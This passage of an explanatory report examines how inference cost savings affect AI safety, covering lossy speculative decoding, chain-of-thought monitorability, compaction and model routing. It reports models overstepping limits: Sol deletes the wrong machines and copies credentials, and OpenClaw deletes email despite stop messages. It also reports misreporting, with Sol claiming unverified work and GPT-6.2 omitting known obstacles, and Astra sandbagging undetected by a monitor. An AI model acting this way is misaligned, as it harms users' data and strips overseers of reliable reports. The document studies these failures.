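|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 101.9 | 78.2 | 90.9 | 68.2 |
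| Prompt injection | 91.5 | 70.0 | 98.3 | 75.5 |
| Programming | 94.7 | 87.4 | 93.3 | 81.4 |
| Maths | 100.0 | 93.2 | 97.6 | 91.5 |

The Llama model resisted 91.5% of the jailbreak prompts on its own and about 66% on average with a lossy rule. The exact rule should have scored 100 on every test, but it scored 90.9 on Llama's jailbreaks, where resistance fell to about 84%. Some of the apparent damage therefore comes from rounding, errors by the automatic judge or a flaw in the software. But the lossy rules did considerably worse than the exact one on every test.

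Resistance to attacks often began to fall when the software was accepting around 30% of drafted tokens, while maths and programming scores often held up until it was accepting about 70%. An engineer who watched only those scores could easily miss the earlier drop in resistance.

The rules also differ a lot in how much of the advantage they keep. With Qwen on jailbreaks, the rule that accepts close second choices kept 99.3%, and the worst rule kept 56.6%.

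Kadadekar also tested typical acceptance and found no loss of safety, with only 2 to 4 of 953 results changing in each pair of models. This conflicts little with the findings of Zhang and colleagues, because typical acceptance at temperature zero is almost as strict as the exact rule, whereas the rules they tested can stay lenient. The bonus rule, for instance, accepts a token that the main model would never have picked with probability ε.

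### Why refusals suffer first

Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the damage a lossy rule can do to a model's average score on a test:

change in score ≤ Σ D(t) × I(t).

Here D(t) is the most the rule can shift the main model's probabilities at position t in the answer, and I(t) is the most that one token at that position can change the average score. On the attack tests, both were largest at the start of the answer. If a reply opens with "Sure", the main model tends to go on complying, even if it would rarely have chosen that opening itself. In maths and programming, I(t) is spread more evenly across the answer, because a mistake at almost any step can make the result wrong.

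This suggests that applying the exact rule to the first few tokens and the lossy rule to the rest could limit the damage. For Qwen, applying the exact rule to just the first token improved the jailbreak score by 27 points. Llama gained only 4 points when the exact rule covered one token but 32 when it covered four, with almost no loss of speed.

A larger main model did not solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues used a Llama model with 70 billion weights, lossy rules kept only 57% of its advantage on jailbreaks. Protecting the first token raised this to 69%.

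### Which rule do companies use?

According to Zhang and colleagues, Google reports using speculative decoding for the AI Overviews in its search results and for its Gemma 4 models. OpenAI describes most of its inference savings as preserving the output, which is consistent with an exact rule. But a company that says it uses speculative decoding may be using either an exact or a lossy rule, and widely used serving programs, including vLLM and SGLang, support both. According to Kadadekar, vendors' documentation gives speeds and acceptance rates but no evidence that behaviour stays the same.

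Exact speculative decoding matters for alignment only if its software contains a bug. A lossy rule matters even when it works as intended, as quantization does. It lets some of the draft model's decisions reach the user, so the draft model's own safety training matters too.

The lossy rules also gave surprisingly little extra speed on ordinary work. On the maths and programming tests, they made the main models about 1.8 times faster on average, and the exact rule was nearly as fast. They gained more speed on the attack prompts, where it is least useful to an honest customer. More aggressive settings can be faster than these averages, but a lab that values its safety training has a fairly weak reason to use them.

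### Rounding, batches and chips

Rounding explains most of the small differences between mathematically equivalent methods. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

Answers at temperature zero vary on a busy service mainly because the batch size changes, which changes the order in which numbers are added. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, showed that the long-standing explanation, that a chip does many additions at once and finishes them in an unpredictable order, was mostly wrong. Running the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip gives exactly the same result every time. Because the cause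 is batch size, the problem isn't limited to graphics chips, as Willison (2025) noted.

Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) describes a demonstration in which 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers. All the answers matched when the kernels added numbers in the same order at every batch size. SGLang's developers soon used this work to build a deterministic mode, described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

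Making output deterministic slows generation. Morph, which sells code-editing models, puts the overhead at about 34%. *LLM-42*, by Gond, Kamath and colleagues, adapts speculative decoding to reduce this overhead. The system generates tokens with fast ordinary kernels, checks them with a fixed order of addition, and redoes any that differ. It can limit the extra work to requests that need deterministic output.

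Answers also vary between chips. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In a common 16-bit format, accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9%, or about three of its 30 problems, and the length of answers varied by up to 9,000 tokens. Doing the calculations at 32 bits removed most of the variation, but it takes much more computing.

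Kernels that compute the same way at every batch size can still give different results on different chips, because chips can round the same operation differently. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) proposes a system that uses only operations with standardised rounding, so that different types of chip give identical results.

Rounding differences don't seem to make models more harmful. When Kadadekar switched from one 16-bit format to another, the wording of roughly half the answers changed, but no safety score moved by more than 2.7 percentage points. In a manual check of 600 changed answers, none had switched between refusal and compliance. At ordinary temperatures, random sampling causes far more variation than rounding does.

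### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Software errors can do much more damage than rounding. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic found three separate causes, which it explained on September 17 in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025).

On August 5, Anthropic's system began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which engineers had set up for an upcoming version with a million-token context. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to those servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

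The routing was also "sticky", so if a user's first message went to the wrong server, later ones would probably go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds were almost unaffected. The misrouted share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

The second fault began on August 25, when Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. An optimization meant to speed up generation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week. It was probably the same episode that Willison (2025) reported on August 30, when Anthropic blamed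 an update to its inference software for 56.5 hours of degraded answers from Opus 4.1.

The third fault was in the step that chooses the next token. Before choosing, the software narrows the vocabulary to the most likely candidates, an operation called top-k. Anthropic used an approximate version on TPUs because an exact one was slower. The approximation sometimes dropped the most likely token, although it was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely candidates, which hardly matter.

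The model calculated probabilities at 16 bits, but the compiler, which translates Anthropic's code for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits to make them faster. Different steps could then give different tokens the highest probability, and the most likely token could be dropped. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a case where this happened at temperature zero. In late August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding the bug in approximate top-k.

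The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Engineers never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there anyway.

A dropped token could in principle greatly affect safety. If "Sorry" were dropped in the earlier example, the model would have to open with "Sure", and its chance of refusing would fall from 70% to zero. Anthropic describes the damage as a loss of quality and doesn't say whether refusals changed.

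### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks, but none detected the problems users were describing. One reason, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), was that "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A model that writes one wrong token in a maths solution may correct it and still reach the right answer, so its score hardly changes. An evaluation on a correctly configured server also couldn't reveal that real requests were going to other servers.

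The three faults also had different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, which made the errors harder to reproduce. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected the increase with the load-balancing change. Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), first listed the misrouting as a resolved bug on September 9, five weeks after it began, and described it as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests.

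Efficiency work changed the behaviour of Anthropic's models without anyone intending it. The corrupted output and the top-k fault both came from code meant to make generation faster, and load balancing made the misrouting much worse. Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and nothing in its account contradicts this.

Anthropic replaced approximate top-k with the exact version, accepting a small loss of efficiency, and moved more of the calculation to 32 bits. It added a check for unexpected characters before each release. It also promised more sensitive evaluations, better debugging tools, and quality tests that run continuously on the servers customers use.

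InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by "the apparent absence of unit tests", which check one small piece of code at a time. Comparing approximate top-k with an exact sort would be a simple way to catch a missing top token. But it might still have missed this bug, because the operation could work correctly on its own and fail inside the full system.

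Continuous tests on the model servers would also catch few faults in other parts of a product, such as those from the three Claude Code changes that Anthropic traced in 2026.

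## What changes when a model reasons less or keeps less of the conversation?

Reasoning less makes each request cheaper, but it usually leaves less for a safety monitor to read. OpenAI's evidence is mixed on whether reasoning less makes the model behave worse. The evidence about conversation history is firmer. In one set of experiments, seven models never broke a rule while they had the full conversation, but broke it 30% of the time after a summary replaced the earlier part.

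### How labs shorten reasoning

Customers pay for reasoning tokens at the same rate as any other output, so a model that thinks for 20,000 tokens before a short answer runs up nearly all of its bill on thinking. The effort setting controls this most directly. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, had OpenAI's models draw a pelican on a bicycle at several settings and published what each drawing cost. Dividing the cost by the price of output tokens gives a rough token count:

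| Effort | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| High | 18.4¢ (3,700 tokens) | 11.6¢ (2,900 tokens) |
| Extra high | 33.9¢ (6,800 tokens) | 17.7¢ (4,400 tokens) |
| Max | 63.2¢ (12,600 tokens) | 88.7¢ (22,200 tokens) |

Moving from high to max more than tripled the cost for the older model and multiplied it by nearly eight for the newer one. Each figure comes from a single drawing, so a second attempt could give quite different numbers.

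Adaptive thinking, where the model sets how much it reasons on each turn, saves tokens on easy turns but depends on the model recognising the hard ones. In one case, Claude invented a version number on a turn where it had done no reasoning.

Developers can also train a model to need fewer tokens, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. The company hasn't published its formula, but a simple version would be

reward = success − λ × tokens,

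where success is 1 if the model completes the task and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is a small penalty per token. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per 1,000 tokens. A correct solution earns 0.80 if it takes 20,000 tokens and 0.95 if it takes 5,000. Spending 5,000 tokens on checking the work costs 0.05, so training encourages the check only if it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. Much of what this removes is probably repetition that nobody will miss. But the same penalty applies to a sentence warning the user about a problem, so training would discourage the warning unless the developer also rewarded honest reports.

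### How to score a monitor

Labs watch their agents partly by having a second model, called a monitor, read the chain of thought. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from that text what the agent is doing. OpenAI measures it with tests from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025).

*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses six of these tests, in which a monitor reads the reasoning and some information about the task, but not the final answer. In some tests, the researchers add something to the question that might influence the model, and the monitor has to tell whether it did. In others, the monitor predicts a property of the final answer, or the researchers check whether the reasoning reveals the steps needed to solve the task.

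OpenAI reports the results as g-mean², which is built from two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

The true positive rate is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of good cases that it doesn't flag. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes files in 100 of 1,000 runs. A monitor that flags 80 of those runs and clears 810 of the other 900 scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that never flags anything would be right 90% of the time, but it scores 0 × 1 = 0, and one that flags everything also scores 0. A monitor can score well even when most of its flags are wrong. The one that scored 0.72 flagged 90 good runs and 80 bad ones.

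Tests of outside influence are harder to score, because the model might have given the same answer anyway. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) counts an influence as the cause only if the result would not have happened without it, which nobody can observe in a single run. Researchers therefore run each question with and without the influence. OpenAI also filters the cases to reduce the effect of random variation.

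### Longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor

OpenAI found that its monitor, GPT-5 Thinking, generally did better when the chain of thought was longer, as Guan and colleagues had found. Monitors that could read the reasoning also did much better than monitors that saw only the agent's actions and final outputs. Lowering a model's effort to save money may therefore make it harder to oversee, even if its behaviour doesn't change. This would apply to Anthropic's lower default effort for Claude Code in March 2026, and to OpenAI's experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol's hidden reasoning setting if those experiments lowered it.

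On moral questions where a user suggested an answer, GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely than GPT-5.5 to write that the suggestion had influenced it, so the monitor missed more cases. Sol's reasoning was also shorter. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, the gap narrowed substantially but didn't disappear, which suggests that length explains part of it.

A monitor that reads only a model's reasoning will miss problems that appear only in the final answer, however long the reasoning is. In tests with broken tools and impossible coding tasks, Sol often noted in its reasoning that a tool was unavailable, and sometimes planned to be open about it, but then presented unverified work as finished in its final answer.

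Models are also less able to manipulate a long chain of thought. OpenAI measures this by giving a model instructions about its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. With chains of about 5,000 tokens, Sol followed the instructions 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI treats a rise in this ability as an early warning that a model could learn to hide its reasoning. But across the 12 models in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, the relationship between this control and monitorability depended on the instruction and the test.

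Guan and colleagues also found that a smaller model reasoning for longer can match the ability of a larger model reasoning briefly and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computing in total. A company that picks the cheapest way to reach a given level of ability would therefore tend to choose the larger model, which is harder to monitor.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it managed to underperform deliberately without the monitor noticing. OpenAI thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It is still investigating the cause, and nothing so far links the decline to saving money. *Astra appears to think without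 showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to safety researchers, Astra reasons less in visible text.

OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. In similar tests of GPT-5.6, OpenAI judged misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought. If it did so again, Astra may have received fewer flags partly because it writes down less of its reasoning. That probably isn't the whole explanation, since Astra was also less likely to take destructive actions in simulated workplaces, where testers can see the actions directly.

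### Does more thinking make a model safer?

OpenAI says that reasoning helps its models follow specific safety policies and resist attempts to bypass them. This is plausible, because a model that thinks first can compare a request with the rules before committing to an opening like "Sure". But OpenAI is describing reasoning models in general and doesn't compare levels of reasoning effort.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests the opposite. In simulated coding work, Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI also gives examples from its staff's use of Sol. One person authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so without asking it ran a destructive cleanup on three others, which may have destroyed unsaved work. When another job couldn't read its files, Sol searched hidden folders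 for login credentials and copied them to a different machine. Sol also updated a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although its reasoning showed that it hadn't.

OpenAI suspects that part of the cause of the increase is Sol's greater persistence at the highest effort settings, which OpenAI's staff use widely. The effects were stronger with system prompts that emphasised persistence. The rates were low overall, and OpenAI compared two models rather than effort levels of the same model, so the comparison can't show how much of the increase came from effort. To find out, OpenAI could run Sol on the same tasks at every effort level and count how often it oversteps and how often it gives up too early or invents something.

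High effort may cause more overstepping, but it also makes the overstepping easier to catch because the monitor has more to read. Lowering effort could therefore reduce both the number of incidents and the share of them that anyone notices.

### GPT-6.2's shorter reasoning

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on November 17, 2026, promising better results on demanding tasks "with fewer output tokens" (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (micjm, 2026) found a matching drop in reasoning in Agent Duel, micjm's system for having models compete on the same real tasks. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had reasoned about as much as their opponents, but both 6.2 models reasoned unusually little.

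The fall in reasoning is unlikely to be due to chance. If nothing had changed, a fall this large would appear about once in 8,000 tries for Sol and once in 160 for Astra. Total output also fell, though the evidence for this is somewhat weaker (p-values of 0.0055 and 0.022). In Willison's drawings, Astra used fewer tokens at high and extra-high effort but more at max, so the reduction may not hold at every setting.

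In two of OpenAI's safety tests, both models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this under "Blocker Deception". The models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that some early testers complained that the models got stuck in loops or stopped before finishing a task. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements.

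No published evidence shows that thinking less caused the models to leave out obstacles. A penalty on tokens could discourage warnings, as in the earlier example, but so could many other changes in training.

There is also some evidence against the idea. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the models omit "known obstacles". This suggests that the models had already identified the problem and left it out of the report, in which case more thinking might not have helped. OpenAI also found that adding instructions to Codex substantially reduced the omissions, which fits a reporting habit better than a lack of thought. The comparisons are also hard to combine, because OpenAI compared both new models with GPT-6 Astra, whereas micjm compared the new Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol. Running the two obstacle tests on one model at several effort levels would be more informative.

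### How compaction works

An agent can work for hours, building up a history too long for the context window, which is the most text the model can take in at once. Before the history outgrows the window, the software that runs the agent compacts it, normally by having the same model summarize it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that this usually happens when the window is 90 to 95% full. *Slipstream* (2026) describes systems that compact much earlier because models use very long contexts less well.

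Compaction can be better than dropping old messages. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines GPT-5.6 Sol's poor score on a set of puzzle games. The standard test software deleted Sol's reasoning after every move, much as Anthropic's caching bug had done in Claude Code. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two changes, so compaction may account for only a small part of the improvement.

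Salle and colleagues also found that newer models lost little ability. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each did about as well on long tasks when compaction began at 160,000 tokens as when it began at 380,000. With early compaction, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 instead of about 0.60 on reproducing research papers. A company could save more by having a cheap model write the summaries, but the results depend on the main model. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote them, Opus 4.6 did about as well as before on the research papers, while GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43.

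### What the summaries leave out

These scores don't show whether the agent still has its instructions. One of the benchmarks, ProgramBench, asks an agent to rebuild a program from scratch. Three rules against cheating forbid it to copy the original, use the internet, or just wrap the original in new code. The rules appear once, in the first message. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The model writes each new summary from the previous one, so a rule that has been left out doesn't come back.

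This happened even though the software explicitly prompted for constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 rules per summary, and Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. Some agents cheated, but they started before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain why they started.

The pattern was similar in 44 real coding sessions. Salle and colleagues identified 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction, and the next summary kept 81% of them. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can recover instructions about what to build from the files it has already written, but a request not to touch something may exist only in the conversation.

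In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested what agents do after they lose a rule because their conversation history was compacted. In one scenario, a company forbids its assistant to email anyone outside the company. After a long stretch of other work, the software compacts the history, and the user asks the assistant to send a contract to an outside lawyer. Chen ran nine such scenarios on seven models. With the full history, no model broke a rule. After compaction, the models broke the rules 30% of the time on average, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5.

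The missing rule almost certainly causes the violations. In runs on five of the models, including some where an attacker interfered with the history, agents never broke a rule that was still in the summary, but broke 38% of those that had been dropped. In one test, removing the rule from a summary by hand led to violations in 60% of runs, and putting it back reduced them to zero. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents likewise stayed within their limits in every run where the summary included those limits, and overstepped much more often only when it omitted them.

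The choice of model that writes the summary can affect rule-following more than the choice of model that acts on it. Agents working from GLM-5.1's summaries broke the rule in 7 to 13% of runs, whichever of three models was acting. With summaries from DeepSeek or Claude, they broke it in 33 to 93% of runs. So a company that switches summarisers to save money could change how well its agent follows rules, even if the agent's own weights stay the same.

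Chen's 30% is probably higher than the rate in a typical product, because the summaries in these tests were very short. As the summary limit fell from 300 words to 15, violations rose from 7% to 28%. The increase was also mostly in company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, where violations rose by 50 percentage points. They rose by only 6 points for things the models often refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number. Compaction mainly removes instructions that exist only in the context and leaves what the model learned in training intact.

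### The agent that deleted email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and said "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison). Goldman (2026) reports in *Fortune* that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue's real inbox was much larger, and she said its size triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction.

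The agent began deleting email. Yue sent several messages telling it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer hosting it and shut it down. *Fortune* says that the agent deleted the whole inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it attempted to delete emails.

The explanation is Yue's own, and nobody seems to have checked it independently. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her saying she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find but might have missed one. Compaction also doesn't obviously explain why the agent ignored her messages telling it to stop, since she sent them after it had started deleting emails.

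Still, a lost instruction is a believable cause. Salle and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2026) in which instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" remained after compaction only about 17% of the time. That is far below the 81% in the coding sessions, but Wang and colleagues mostly tested open models and focused on this kind of side condition.

### Deleting parts of the KV cache

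Software can also shorten the history without rewriting it, through KV-cache eviction, which deletes the stored keys and values of tokens that seem unimportant, for example because the model has given them little attention. The text stays in the conversation log, but the model can no longer attend to those tokens.

*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) found that some instructions lose influence much faster than others as the software deletes more of the cache. Some instructions depend heavily on a few tokens, and some eviction rules remove more of one instruction than of another. Suppose a system prompt has 100 tokens about tone and 20 about keeping a password secret, and the software deletes half of the 120. If it deletes evenly, 10 of the password tokens remain. If it keeps more of the tone instructions, it could delete all 20. The model would still answer in the right tone, so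 a quick check would miss the loss. The size of the effect depends on both the eviction rule and the model.

Eviction is harder to inspect than compaction because the conversation log still looks complete when the model can no longer use part of it. With compaction, a developer can read the summary and see that a rule is missing. It isn't clear how much this difference matters in commercial services. OpenAI mentions managing the KV cache in its account of GPT-5.6 savings but doesn't say whether that includes deleting parts of it.

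### Keeping rules in the context

Chen's fix for compaction copies each rule back into the context, word for word, after every summary. This took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in the main experiments. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) uses a classifier to find the rules first so the software can keep them unchanged. This preserved 95% of the rules when the software cut the text to a quarter of its length, and 80% when it cut it to a tenth. The other rules were lost because the classifier missed them or they didn't fit.

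A developer can also put rules in the system message, which many agent programs leave out of compaction. Chen gave three models the same rules in different places and measured how much violations rose afterwards:

| Where the rule was | Rise in violations (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| System message | 0 |
| User's instruction | 50 |
| Memory entry | 45 |
| Output from a tool | 33 |

This helps the developer more than the user, whose instructions usually arrive in the conversation.

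For actions like deleting email, it is safest to have ordinary software block the action until the user approves it, so that the protection doesn't depend on what remains in the model's context. OpenAI's agent software already applies approval policies while the agent is running, instead of writing them into its tool descriptions. OpenAI did this to save money, since keeping the start of the prompt unchanged lets the system reuse cached results.

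## What happens when a request is sent to a cheaper model?

The answer is often just as good, and a less capable model may be safer for some dangerous requests. But if the cheaper model fails more often, the failure rate users face depends on which requests are sent to that model. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly published safety results for individual models, not for the systems that choose between them.

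### How the GPT-5 router worked

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the version in ChatGPT consisted of several models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a fast model, gpt-5-main, answered most questions, and a slower one, gpt-5-thinking, handled harder problems. A router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether it needed tools and what the user explicitly asked for. For example, a user could write "think hard about this" to ask for the slower model.

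The system card doesn't give the router's formula. A simple router would estimate how likely each model is to answer correctly and choose the large one only if

large model's chance − small model's chance > threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 5 percentage points. If the small model would get a question right 90% of the time and the large one 93%, the question goes to the small model, because the gain is only 3 points. Raising the threshold saves more money. The rule doesn't measure harm, so a dangerous request can still count as easy.

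OpenAI kept training its router on signals from real use, including when people switched models, which answers they preferred and whether answers were correct. These signals are reasonable for improving quality but could make the router less safe. Somebody who wants help with a scam may switch models after a refusal and stay with a model that gives a useful answer. The router could then learn to send such requests to whichever model complies more often. OpenAI doesn't report that this happened, and it may have used other signals to prevent it. But continuous training means the router's choices could change even if neither model does.

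Once a ChatGPT user reached a usage limit, a mini version of each model answered their remaining questions, whatever they asked. Even if the router recognised that a question about an overdose needed careful reasoning, a user over the limit would still get the mini version.

### What became of the router

OpenAI said at launch that it planned to combine the fast and thinking models into one. The router broke for part of the first day, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Within a week, ChatGPT offered a choice between automatic routing, the fast model and the thinking model.

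Altman also said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%. The router had increased these users' use of the expensive model. In December 2025, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had removed automatic routing for people on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. They now got the fast model unless they chose a reasoning model themselves, so removing a router could also save money.

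### The arithmetic of mixed service

If a share s of requests goes to the small model, the failure rate for the whole service is

overall rate = s × small model's rate + (1 − s) × large model's rate.

Suppose a failure means complying with a harmful request, and that the small model fails on 2% of such requests and the large one on 0.5%. If 85% of requests go to the small model, the overall rate is

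0.85 × 2% + 0.15 × 0.5% = 1.775%.

If the small model costs a tenth as much to run as the large one, this split cuts the average cost by 76.5%. But a lab that published only the large model's result would report a rate of 0.5%, less than a third of what its users face.

The calculation assumes that harmful requests go to the small model as often as other requests do. If harmful requests tend to look simple and 95% of them go to the small model, the rate rises to 1.925%. If all of them go there, the rate reaches 2%.

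Which requests the router sends to the small model matters more if some are harder to refuse. Suppose 200 of 1,000 harmful requests are disguised as easy homework questions, and both models fail on these six times as often as on the rest. The small model fails on 6% of the disguised requests and 1% of the others, while the large model fails on 1.5% and 0.25%. Their overall failure rates are still 2% and 0.5%. In each row below, the router sends 850 requests to the small model and 150 to the large one.

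| Requests sent to the large model | Failures per 1,000 | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 150 chosen at random | 17.75 | 1.78% |
| 150 undisguised requests | 18.88 | 1.89% |
| 150 disguised requests | 13.25 | 1.33% |

A router that recognizes requests disguised as simple prevents about a quarter of the failures, while one that misses them does slightly worse than choosing a model at random. The service costs about the same in all three cases. An attacker who learns which requests the router treats as simple can also deliberately get requests sent to the small model.

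The gap between real models can be much larger than in this example. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks about non-violent crime, gpt-5-main gave unsafe answers 6.6% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 0.5%. If 85% of requests again went to the cheaper model, here gpt-5-main, the overall rate would be about 5.7%. This estimate applies to deliberate attacks, not ordinary traffic, and the true split may have been quite different.

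### Moving people in distress to another model

Routing can also be a safety measure, and it doesn't always send requests to a cheaper model. In September 2025, OpenAI said it would start sending sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had picked. It said its reasoning models applied safety guidelines more consistently.

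Some users were angry to find that ChatGPT was switching them away from GPT-4o, an older model they preferred. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the switch applied to individual messages and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked. Users who didn't ask might not have known that a different model had answered them.

On October 3, OpenAI updated its default fast model and began sending these conversations to it instead, saying it now handled them as well as the reasoning model did. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the updated model with the August version. The share of answers that complied with OpenAI's policies rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on a test about delusions, psychosis and mania, and from 50.7% to 97.6% on a test about unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

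OpenAI built these tests around cases where its existing models did badly, so the August model would have scored well above 27.3% on typical conversations. The results support using the fast model for people in distress, but they come from testing that model by itself, so they don't show how often the router detected distress. A person whose distress the router missed would have stayed with the model they had chosen.

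### Switching models after a safeguard blocks a request

Users of GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, decide whether to switch models. OpenAI says that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier models' safeguards. The safeguards also block some harmless work, so ChatGPT and Codex let users retry a prompt on what OpenAI calls "lower-capability models".

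It isn't clear which models these are. OpenAI runs Sol and Terra with new classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer as the model writes it, but it doesn't say whether Luna has them too. If a retry went to Luna, the safeguards might change along with the model.

Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic limits to vetted partners, but Fable adds classifiers that look for risky requests. When a classifier triggers in one of Anthropic's apps, the latest Opus model automatically answers instead and the user gets a notice, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models. The API blocks the request by default and returns a reason. Developers can turn on automatic fallback, and the response then records that the model changed.

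Anthropic later began to vary the replacement model by topic, as described in its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Model the user chose | Offensive hacking | Risky biology | Building frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 or 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
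| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback |

The app labels each replacement answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Users can turn the feature off, and a blocked request then pauses the conversation. If they leave it on, the conversation stays with the replacement model until they switch back, so a question about a virus can change which model writes their code an hour later. The classifiers check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so the user may not have written the text that triggers a switch.

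Anthropic's *Classifier Fallback & Billing* calls the safeguards "deliberately conservative" and acknowledges that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live* repeats an early figure from Anthropic that they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate is probably much higher for biologists, since Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research.

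Saving money doesn't seem to be the purpose of the switch. Anthropic charges the Opus rate for the replacement answer. For some topics, it also charges for the blocked request, which it says helps disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

At launch, Fable 5 had one safeguard that took effect without notifying the user. When users asked for help with frontier AI development, Fable still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers less effective. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

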